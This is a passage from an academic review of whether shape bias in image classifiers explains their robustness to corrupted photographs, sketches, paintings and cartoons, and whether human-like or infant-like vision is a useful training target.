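Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, favoured CSS on every row. For noise it gave $t = 3.41$ and $p = 0.0005$. The same test on Heinert and colleagues' classifiers gives a $t$ of about 3.4 for the advantage of shape-image accuracy over the cue-conflict score, although the test is only approximate for rank correlations.

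CSS and shape bias also overlap, with a correlation of 0.64. A partial correlation estimates how much one measure adds once the other is known. For shape bias and noise robustness, with CSS held constant, it is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.64 \times 0.81}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.64^2)(1 - 0.81^2)}} \approx 0.23$$

With shape bias held constant instead, the partial correlation between CSS and noise robustness is about 0.69. Once a model's CSS is known, its shape bias therefore adds little information about its noise robustness.

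CSS has weaknesses too. With 72 pairs, each pair is worth 1.4 points, so small differences between models mean little. The pictures can only show what the generator can draw, and the noise test doesn't cover fog or blur. The top scorers are DINOv2, which trained on 142 million pictures, and image–text models, many of which also trained on far more pictures than ImageNet has. Extra data had the largest effect on robustness among the 52 models that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared, so it could have raised both the anagram scores and the noise scores here. Doshi and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two scores after controlling for training data or ImageNet accuracy.

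### Local contours and global shape

A third approach removes one cue from ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy falls. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* does this with 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Shuffling a three-by-three grid of tiles disrupts an object's overall layout, which the paper calls global shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up the contours of the object's parts, or local shape. A bilateral filter suppresses texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the intact ones, for networks and for 20 people.

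| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but 28% without local shape. The researchers concluded that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

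The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have made texture look more important. Shuffling also creates artificial borders between tiles, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

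The researchers also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. On everyday photographs, removing shape reduced accuracy the most. Networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour, except on chest images, which are already grey. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy than the others when the filter smoothed away texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Making a satellite network rely more on shape could therefore deprive it of its most useful cue. The paper doesn't measure robustness to corruption, so it doesn't show whether its reliance scores predict that robustness.

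Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects the conclusion that CNNs have no built-in texture bias. Kayyam argues that the earlier cue-conflict test misleads because texture covers the background, and that the earlier suppression test misleads because some of each cue survives. Kayyam instead tests networks on artificial images 28 pixels wide. In training, every square contains stripes and every circle contains dots, so a network can solve the task using either shape or texture. Kayyam trained a CNN, a vision transformer, a plain network without convolution and a "sparse" CNN that keeps only its strongest responses, ten times for each condition.

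All the networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed texture. They also did better on texture alone than on shape alone. The sparse CNN relied more on shape, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The abstract of the full paper, *Position*, attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments of contour rather than a grasp of the whole object's structure.

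Kayyam attributes texture's advantage over shape to the architecture of CNNs, whose small filters and pooling discard spatial relationships. The experiment only partly supports this, because texture also beat shape in the networks without convolution. The task may make texture easier to learn, since stripes or dots fill the whole object, while a circle and a square of that size differ mainly at their corners. Kayyam also states that shape matters for robustness but does not test this.

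The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* counts short contours as shape and Kayyam doesn't. Both sets of results, and ResNet-50's anagram score of 16.7%, are consistent with standard CNNs using contour fragments and surface patterns but making little use of how the parts are arranged. The anagram results are evidence against extending the architectural argument to transformers, since two models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored 23.6% and 77.8%.

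### Ability and preference as predictors

Kim and colleagues' replacement test gives separate shape and texture scores, each from 0 to 1, for networks whose robustness other studies have measured. For the shape images, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew its contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People named the correct class for 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

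The paper relates these scores only to ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but three of its ResNet-50s come from the 2019 study. The table lists their scores beside that study's mean corruption errors, where lower is better.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape score | Texture score | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 76.7 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 73.8 |
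| SIN and ImageNet | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 69.3 |

Shape-ResNet has a clearly higher shape score than the ordinary network, although their shape biases are almost the same. Its greater robustness had seemed to contradict the shape explanation, but the three networks rank in the same order by shape score as by robustness. Similarly, the eight networks trained with modern recipes have cue-conflict shape biases of 19% to 22%, no higher than the ordinary network's, but their shape scores range from about 0.74 to 0.85. One such network in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection also did much better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one.

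The match is imperfect. Training with PixMix gave a ResNet-50 about the same accuracy on ImageNet-C as that recipe, but a shape score of only 0.66. The scores also depend on which object classes the test includes. When Kim and colleagues tested on classes that neither shape nor texture clearly identifies, they no longer detected a shift towards shape after any of the four kinds of training they expected to cause one.

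The ability to recognise shape predicts robustness to common corruptions better than a preference for shape does. Two large collections of models support this with different shape tests, and the advantage is too large to attribute to chance. This is reasonably good evidence about prediction, mostly for noise, filtering and contrast, but weak evidence that recognising shape makes a network robust. The white contours, smoothed photographs and anagrams used in the tests all look unlike ImageNet photographs, so a network that copes well with unfamiliar pictures for any reason will score higher on them. Robustness could therefore be causing the higher shape scores.

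Only an experiment that directly improves shape recognition can settle whether it makes networks more robust. In the closest one so far, Mummadi and colleagues' edge-trained network recognised contours well but did slightly worse than an ordinary network on corrupted photographs, which is evidence against the shape explanation. Edge maps capture shape only crudely, so a fuller test would raise a network's anagram score without changing its data or architecture.

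The new measures predict adversarial robustness no better than the old one. Kim and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained against attacks of up to 1/255 had the same shape score as the ordinary network, 0.56, although such training makes a network much harder to attack. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that the anagram score stayed flat as networks were trained against larger attacks.

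## Recognising sketches, paintings and cartoons

If relying on shape helps with any kind of changed image, it should help with drawings, which most closely match the "texture erased" condition of the two-cue model. Shape bias was associated with better accuracy under style changes among Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50s and in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. But a network could also do well on drawings because its training data included pictures that look like drawings.

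### What the test sets take away

The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have no colour and little surface texture, though some texture remains because artists draw fur with strokes that look like fur. Wang and colleagues tested an AlexNet that classified one drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence.

ImageNet-R images lose less information than sketches do, but more of what remains is misleading. A toy or an embroidery has the texture of plastic or thread instead of the real object's, much as in a cue-conflict image, though colour often remains. Some of the set's images hardly count as renditions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted the images by whether they keep fine-grained texture and found that at least 5% belonged with natural images.

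Shi and colleagues tested Informative Dropout on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because earlier test collections contained only photographs, which differed in camera or source dataset, and ordinary networks already coped well with those differences. They took the seven classes that several existing collections shared (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and added pictures from Google Images. PACS has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

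Researchers normally take a network pretrained on ImageNet, train it on three of the four kinds of image in PACS, and test it on the fourth. A network tested on PACS sketches has therefore trained on cartoons and paintings, whereas a network tested on ImageNet-Sketch has usually trained only on photographs. This makes gains on PACS weaker evidence than gains on ImageNet-Sketch that a network can handle an unfamiliar style.

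### Scores after stylised training

The 2019 stylised training helps classifiers recognise drawings at ImageNet scale. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) compares it with random convolutions, which augment the training images by passing them through filters with random weights and use no paintings. The table also includes results for Wang and colleagues' method, which they compared with a slightly better AlexNet.

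| AlexNet training | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.28% |
| Stylised images | 17.62% |
| Random convolutions | 18.09% |
| Ordinary (Wang and colleagues' baseline) | 12.04% |
| Penalty on local patches | 13.06% |

Stylised training raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points, a large gain relative to the baseline, but the network still misclassified more than four in five drawings. Training with random convolutions did about as well without using any paintings, even though that network was trained from scratch and the network trained on stylised images started from ImageNet weights.

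The penalty on local patches comes closer to teaching shape alone. A small side classifier is trained to identify the object separately from each position in an early layer. Its gradient is reversed before it reaches the main network, as in domain-adversarial training, so the main network has to combine information from across the image. The training images don't change. The method raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by one percentage point. The penalised and ordinary networks both classified 5,025 sketches correctly, and the penalised one got another 1,617 right against 1,098 for the ordinary one. Some of the new successes seem to come from better use of overall form, including an Afghan hound and a stethoscope that the ordinary network had classified as a hook. Some of the new errors also seem to come from relying on overall form, such as keyboards with missing keys that the penalised network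 classified as crossword puzzles.

On PACS sketches, the same penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy from 54.0% to 62.6%, and a version that applied it to a later layer reached 64.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on sketches to colour, which a network can use on the other three kinds of picture in PACS but not on sketches.

Stylising the training images brought similar gains for ResNets. Two of the 2019 networks gained four to six points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 gained about seven points on ImageNet-Sketch.

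Methods that alter style through spatial frequency show the same pattern on PACS. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) changes the strength of an image's wave patterns and emphasises their alignment, which determines where the edges are. The method gained 11.4 points over ordinary training on sketches, 7.5 on paintings and 3.5 on cartoons, and lost a little on photographs. *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (2023) compares the same method with a stronger baseline and reports gains of 7.0, 4.7 and 4.1 points, with a loss of 0.6 on photographs. Sketches gained most in both comparisons, as the stability argument predicts.

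### A direct test of the texture-bias hypothesis

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-R partly to resolve a conflict between two earlier ideas. One was that CNNs' preference for texture harms their robustness, which was supported mostly by evidence from artificial distortions. The other, suggested by Taori and colleagues' results, was that methods that help with artificial distortions don't help with naturally occurring changes. If the second idea were right, the first would have little practical importance. Researchers can test both with paintings and embroideries, because people make them without computer distortion and their textures differ from those of photographs.

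*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, reports that training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs with real blur. The thesis presents these results as clear counterexamples to the second idea, and as support for both the texture-bias hypothesis and a rival hypothesis that diverse data augmentation improves robustness.

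The ImageNet-R result is limited evidence about shape. Altered training images may help with renditions by discouraging reliance on texture or by exposing the network to more variety, and the result fits both explanations. Gavrikov and Keuper's scores lean towards variety, since their network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did better on ImageNet-R than the far more shape-biased network trained only on stylised images.

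Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the methods that helped with renditions did not help with photographs taken in different places. This is modestly consistent with the texture-bias hypothesis, since a new location changes the scene without replacing every surface in it.

### Whether stylised training just teaches the styles

Stylised-ImageNet takes its styles from paintings, and ImageNet-R and PACS both contain paintings. A network trained on a million photographs repainted in the styles of real paintings may recognise a painted dog because it has learned to ignore brushwork, regardless of what it has learned about the shapes of dogs.

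Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) ran the most directly relevant experiment in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*. They restyled a random 10% of the PACS training images with AdaIN and compared three sources of styles. The styles came from the outside collection of paintings that Geirhos and colleagues had used, from the other kinds of picture in the training set (so a photograph might take the style of a cartoon), or only from pictures of the same kind. All three versions used a ResNet-18 and the usual flips, crops and colour changes. The figures are averages over three runs.

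| Source of styles | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | — | 71.91% |
| Outside paintings | 96.29% | 84.60% | 78.81% | 78.90% |
| Other kinds in the training set | 96.27% | 83.17% | 78.90% | 79.87% |
| Same kind only | 96.45% | 80.81% | 78.85% | 77.83% |

Familiarity with paintings seems to help classifiers recognise paintings. On painting tests, restyling the training pictures with outside paintings gave 3.8 points more than using styles from the same kind of picture, though only 1.4 more than using styles from other kinds. On sketches, the outside paintings made little difference, since they added 7.0 points and styles from the same kind of picture added 5.9.

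The researchers also limited the styles to one kind of picture at a time:

| Test pictures | Photograph styles | Painting styles | Cartoon styles | Sketch styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 83.32% | — | 78.22% | 79.75% |
| Cartoons | 78.84% | 78.50% | — | 77.59% |
| Sketches | 73.99% | 74.47% | 79.63% | — |

The source of the styles made little difference to recognising cartoons, but it mattered for sketches and paintings. For sketches, cartoon styles beat the others by about five points, and cartoons are the training pictures most like sketches, with flat surfaces and drawn outlines. For paintings, photograph styles did best by a similar margin. If stylising worked only by making texture useless, all sources of styles should do about equally well, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from training on images similar to the test images.

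The variety of styles also matters. Accuracy on sketches was 74.47% when PACS's own paintings were the only source of styles and 78.90% with a far larger outside collection. The comparison isn't exact, because PACS's paintings weren't repainted when they were the only source.

Another result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from hiding texture. When Somavarapu and colleagues repainted half of the training images instead of a tenth, accuracy on sketches rose to 80.40%, but when they repainted all of them, it fell to 75.36%. Sketches have almost no surface texture, so removing all natural textures from this training should not have lowered accuracy on them. The network evidently learned something useful for sketches from the unaltered images.

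### Shape bias on the PACS networks

The same paper measured shape bias in three ResNet-18s, as well as how much information about shape and texture each network held internally. For the second measurement, the researchers froze each network and trained a new last layer to classify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape named by new layer | Texture named by new layer | Accuracy on sketches |
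|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100.0% | 65.7% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 71.9% |
| The same, with stylising | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Shape bias and sketch accuracy rise together, which Somavarapu and colleagues take as support for encouraging shape bias. But the two measures are not fully independent, because they built these cue-conflict images from PACS's own sketches. A network that is better at PACS sketches will therefore tend to name the shape more often. They tried to limit this by using only sketches that every network had classified correctly, which left at most 45 images per class.

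Even the stylised network followed texture on about 70% of the conflict images where it followed either cue, yet it recognised 79% of the sketches. A network can prefer texture when both cues are present and still use shape when texture is missing. The new-layer results are consistent with this, since stylising added information about shape and removed almost none about texture. Mummadi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about corrupted photographs.

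Nearly half of the total gain in this table came from flips, crops and colour changes, which barely moved shape bias. A plausible reason is that these changes made the networks rely less on colour. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) observes that a network relying on colour will do badly on black drawings, and its procedure for choosing augmentations on PACS picked changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Sketches lack both colour and texture, so a better score on them doesn't show which of the two a network relies on less.

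The benefit of stylising also depends on the dataset. On Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, Somavarapu and colleagues' stylised ResNet-18 averaged 64.45% accuracy, while *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* reports 64.72% for ordinary training. On clip art, ordinary training was ahead by 52.7% to 49.9%. Somavarapu and colleagues concluded that shape bias had helped, based on a comparison with two earlier methods. The two papers list identical scores for another method, so they probably used the same test setup, although differences in training settings could change the scores by a point or two.

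Small differences in PACS scores deserve little weight because one reporting choice can shift a score by more than a point. Somavarapu and colleagues' score on sketches rose from 79.87% to 81.53% when they reported each network at the point in training where it did best on the test pictures, instead of choosing that point with held-out training pictures. Some earlier papers had used the test pictures this way. Gaps like this support *BiasBed*'s recommendation of repeated runs, stated uncertainty and statistical tests for this kind of experiment.

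### Models that have already seen drawings

CLIP and other models trained on web images do far better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet-trained networks. They also tend to have a higher shape bias, but their better results may come partly or wholly from the many drawings in their training data.

In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the images most similar to those in the test sets from CLIP's training data. CLIP still did well, which suggested that it had learned something general. The group later found that this test was incomplete, because removing near-copies of the test drawings left other drawings in the training data. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

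The later study started from 200 million captioned web images. The researchers sorted 19,000 by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers on most of these to sort the rest of the 200 million. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine surface detail and as a rendition if its surfaces were flat or simplified. They set the classifiers so that about 98% of the pictures assigned to each group belonged there, which meant leaving many pictures out. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

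By this count, at least 7.9% of the web images were renditions. So were at least 0.4% of the images in ImageNet, or about 5,000 pictures, although it was supposed to contain only photographs.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The scores below are averages over the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
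|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

When renditions such as sketches, paintings and cartoons were removed from its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy. The natural-only training set also left out ambiguous pictures such as collages, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because models trained on mixes of natural images and renditions, also without ambiguous pictures, did as well as models trained on random web images. Adding more photographs didn't close the gap. From 4 million to 57 million training images, models trained only on natural images scored about 40% as high on renditions as models trained on equally many random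 images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness to renditions comes largely from having trained on them.

A model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings, so some of what it learned from photographs must carry over, and shape is an obvious candidate.

Drawings in the training data could also explain why web-trained models are more shape-biased. Under the sorting rule, a rendition is a picture whose surface detail is missing or simplified, so learning to name millions of them trains a network to use outlines. The drawings would then be a confounder, raising both shape bias and accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, so this is a guess.

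### When texture carries over

Texture can also be the cue that still works when the type of image changes. In street scenes, road, pavement and grass are adjacent flat areas of similar shape, and they differ in their surface. *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) studies networks that learn to label every pixel in scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and then have to label real streets. Earlier methods pushed networks towards shape by stylising the game images or by removing style information inside the network. The paper includes examples of such networks confusing road, pavement and grass.

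They first checked which cue separated the three surfaces in real street photographs. When they plotted edge features, the three classes lay tangled together. When they plotted texture features, the classes fell into clear groups. For texture they used the Gram matrix, which has one entry for each pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = F_i \cdot F_j$$

$F_i$ lists the responses of filter $i$ at every position in the image. The entry is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places, such as one tuned to dark grain and another to fine speckle that are both active across a stretch of asphalt. Summing over positions preserves information about which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

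Their method trains on stylised game images to teach the network shape, and on the originals to teach it texture. Because the game's textures, such as asphalt, differ slightly from real ones, an added loss term keeps the network's Gram matrices close to those of a frozen ImageNet network. Another term encourages the network to learn textures from the photographs that supply the styles.

The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by the area the two cover together and averaged over classes. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained this way with the best earlier result on each test set.

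| Test set | Best earlier method | Shape and texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 44.65 | 46.51 |
| BDD | 39.28 | 42.58 |
| Mapillary | 46.09 | 46.18 |
| SYNTHIA (computer-generated) | 31.34 | 36.30 |

The gains are modest on the three sets of real streets and almost nil on Mapillary. The comparison is also between complete methods, so differences besides texture may contribute. Still, a network trained to learn texture matched or beat all the methods designed to avoid it, under a shift that those methods were designed to handle as a texture problem. The textures of road, pavement and grass stay similar from one dataset to the next, so for these classes the stability argument's first premise, that the shift leaves texture a worse cue than shape, doesn't hold.

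### How much of the gain belongs to shape

Two kinds of experiment push networks trained only on photographs towards shape without stylising the images. The penalty on local patches gained one point on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with seven for stylised training. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34s gained about four points on the same test after learning from an edge-map teacher or an event-camera teacher. Both teachers had trained on pictures that look somewhat like line drawings, so four points probably overstates the effect of shape. These experiments suggest that shape accounts for between one and four points of the roughly seven-point gain from stylised training.

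PACS gives a similarly wide range. Stylising added seven points on sketches. Photograph styles alone could produce two of those points, and restyling each picture to look like others of its own kind produced almost six. The larger figure includes cartoons restyled as other cartoons, which trains the model on images similar to sketches. Even the two-point gain may reflect more varied training images as much as shape bias.

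There is better evidence that shape helps with sketches, paintings and cartoons than with corrupted photographs, where Mummadi and colleagues' edge-trained network did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Several unrelated methods improved accuracy most on sketches, and training on stylised images made information about shape easier to read from the network. But the network with the highest shape bias was not the most accurate on renditions, and a network that still preferred texture recognised most PACS sketches. More than half of web-trained models' accuracy on renditions depends on having renditions in their training data, and how much of the rest comes from shape is unknown.

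## Whether human-like vision is the right target

People can name a line drawing of a giraffe without having practised on line drawings, and they follow shape on almost every cue-conflict image. Much of the appeal of shape bias comes from the inference that, because people rely on shape and are robust, a network that relied on shape as they do ought to be robust too. On this argument, the target is the human shape bias of 95.9%.

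Human vision may be robust for reasons other than its reliance on shape. The case for giving classifiers a human-like shape bias holds only if relying on shape makes people robust and has the same effect in a network, which learns from different data and processes images differently.

### What is known about people

The human preference for shape is less general than one might infer from a score of 95.9%, which comes from 16 everyday categories. People also recognised most of Kim and colleagues' texture images, which show no outline, so they do use texture when it identifies what they are looking at.

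*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested 146 children, 9 adults and five networks on the same recognition task with distorted pictures. By the age of five, children were close to adults in robustness and, like adults, relied heavily on shape. Huber and colleagues argue that experience with distorted images alone can't explain this, because children have seen far fewer images than the networks that match them. Shape reliance and robustness therefore develop together in people. But the networks that matched people did so without the human preference for shape, so that preference isn't the only route to robustness. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that the best models beat people on most of the 17 image sets they tested.

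Adversarial attack is a harder case because primate vision is less clearly robust to it. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes image changes designed to disturb individual recording sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. These sites were about as easy to disturb as units in adversarially trained networks. The method gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so the neurons may be more fragile than measured. But a monkey's decision draws on many sites and could be steadier than any one of them.

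Human robustness may come from varied visual experience rather than from shape bias itself. ImageNet consists of unrelated still photographs, while a child sees the same cup from hundreds of angles. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained general-purpose transformers on the views an agent gets as it moves through a world. The models shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, and controlled experiments showed that the shift came from seeing many views of the same object. If the same holds for people, varied experience could produce both their shape perception and their robustness.

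The eye and the early visual areas of the brain also differ from a network's first layers. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) put a model of the first cortical visual area in front of ordinary networks and made them substantially more robust to corruptions and attacks. Much of the gain against white-box attacks came from random variation in the simulated neurons' responses, which has no obvious connection with a preference for shape.

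Later areas of the human brain also send feedback to earlier ones, which a ResNet-50 cannot do. Laboratory tests flash each picture briefly and follow it with visual noise, partly to limit this feedback, so the published human scores probably depend on it less than everyday vision does.

### A training schedule modelled on infancy

Lu and colleagues have produced the strongest recent support for copying human vision. Their "developmental visual diet" imitates an infant's poor sight and improves it over training, without rewarding the model for classifying by shape. It is based on the theory that people become shape-biased because they start out seeing badly.

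They collected measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years and fitted smooth curves to acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. Each training epoch then counts as a fixed number of months, and the software degrades the photographs to suit that age. For acuity it blurs an image of width $w$ pixels with a Gaussian filter of width

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

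where $x$ is acuity on the optician's scale. An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600. On a 224-pixel image the blur is about 9 pixels at 20/600, 1.5 pixels at 20/100 and 0.3 pixels with normal sight.

For contrast, the software splits each image into its wave patterns and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

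$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ months as a fraction of its mature value. $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the threshold falls. For colour, it mixes a grey copy with the original, $I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$, with $S_t$ rising from 0 to 1.

The main experiments use three versions of the schedule, each with 300 epochs of training. The shape biases are for networks trained on ecoset.

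| Version | Months per epoch | Epochs to reach age 25 | Threshold at birth (share of strongest pattern's power) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 300 | 0.01% | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 2 | 150 | 0.01% | 0.83 |
| Weak | 4 | 75 | 0.04% | 0.70 |

The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34%. The strong version comes close to the human 95.9%, although the two studies average their scores differently. Versions with a longer simulated infancy had a higher shape bias, even though the weak version started with a harsher contrast threshold. In the balanced version, a strong shape bias emerged by 20 simulated months (the tenth epoch) and persisted as the images became clearer.

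Lu and colleagues tested the networks on 16 kinds of degradation covering noise, blur, weather and loss of image quality. At high severity, the infancy-trained network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on loss of image quality. In a separate test with blurred objects and faces, its accuracy fell roughly as people's does. It matched or beat adversarially trained networks on most degradations, but did worse than them on JPEG compression.

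The infancy-trained network's resistance to attack is much less certain, because Lu and colleagues attacked it only with very small budgets.

The networks also seem to recognise shapes better, which can't be inferred from a cue-conflict score alone. Lu and colleagues tested them on IllusionBench, where the elements of a scene are arranged to form a hidden shape, such as city buildings that together look like a teapot. The infancy-trained networks identified the hidden shapes better than the large vision-language models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Networks trained on stylised images did poorly, despite their high shape bias.

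### Whether shape explains the gains

Training a network on blurred, low-contrast, grey images to imitate infant vision changes a good deal besides its reliance on shape. The blur could prepare it for blurred images directly, and the reduced contrast could teach it to ignore faint signals, including noise.

Lu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence by training networks on parts of the schedule. Contrast development alone produced about as much shape bias as the full schedule, but the full schedule gave the strongest and broadest robustness. If shape bias accounted for the gains, the two networks should have been about equally robust. Blur and colour helped with blur corruptions and JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather, much as one would expect from ordinary data augmentation. Each network comes from a single training run, so small differences between them are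 weak evidence.

Plain augmentation doesn't explain everything either, because the ordinary network's training already included random blur, greyscale and brightness changes. Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same degraded images in shuffled order. It gave fewer shape answers than the network that saw them in order of age, so the order affects shape bias. They report this comparison only for shape bias. Testing the shuffled network on corrupted images would help, because if it were equally robust, the extra shape reliance would not be contributing to robustness.

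Other groups have also found benefits from degraded early input. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) reports that training on a developmental progression of images led to more global, shape-based processing, and suggests that impoverished early input acts as a scaffold for later skills. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on videos of objects that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, keeping the frames in their natural order. Networks trained this way before standard training did better than networks with standard training alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. These results strengthen the case for the schedule as a training method, but its mechanism remains about as uncertain as before.

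### Training on brain recordings

A more literal way to copy human, or at least primate, vision is to train a network's internal responses to resemble a brain's. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques as they looked at pictures. They then retrained networks to match the recordings without losing the ability to classify objects, producing networks that resembled the brain to varying degrees.

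The researchers trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' brains, then measured similarity on monkeys whose recordings they had kept out of training. Networks that were more similar to these monkeys' brains also made more human-like decisions and resisted white-box PGD attacks better. This is closer to an experiment than a comparison of finished models would be, because the researchers changed the networks. But the gains carried over only to pictures of a different kind, not to object categories missing from the recordings. General robustness to attack should not depend on which objects the monkeys had seen. The researchers call for larger sets of recordings, which may fix this.

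None of those three measurements concerns shape bias. Shao and colleagues' experiments also suggest caution about explaining such gains by a single visible trait, since copying the frequency use of brain-aligned networks did not reproduce their robustness. Networks may learn something from the recordings that researchers can't summarise as "use shape".

Research on earlier stages of the visual system has found similar results. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes a front end that predicts responses in the second cortical visual area better than previous models. Deeper networks built on top of it recognised unfamiliar kinds of image better and agreed more with human behaviour. Unlike adversarial training, this approach did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

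The link between human-like vision and robustness is weaker across already-trained models. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the most direct survey, covers 118 models and finds only a weak correlation between average similarity to human or primate vision and robustness to attack. Particular measures, mainly those of selectivity for texture or shape, did predict robustness well. This gives the shape hypothesis some support, but adversarial training could also produce such a link, since it raises both shape bias and resistance to attack.

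Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categorization either. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 17 of the most robust classifiers agreed with people's categories between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time, against a ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%. The more robust classifiers among them were not more human-like.

### Training on human judgements

Recordings are scarce, but it is easy to ask people which things are alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, turned a modest set of such answers into a very large training set. Their method has four steps:

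1. Take an existing set of answers in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The set covers 1,854 objects.
2. Adjust the internal descriptions of a large image–text model with a single linear transformation, so that its similarities predict what people chose and how unsure they were. This model is the teacher.
3. Group ImageNet photographs by the teacher's similarities, draw triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another, and have the teacher judge each triplet.
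4. Fine-tune other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

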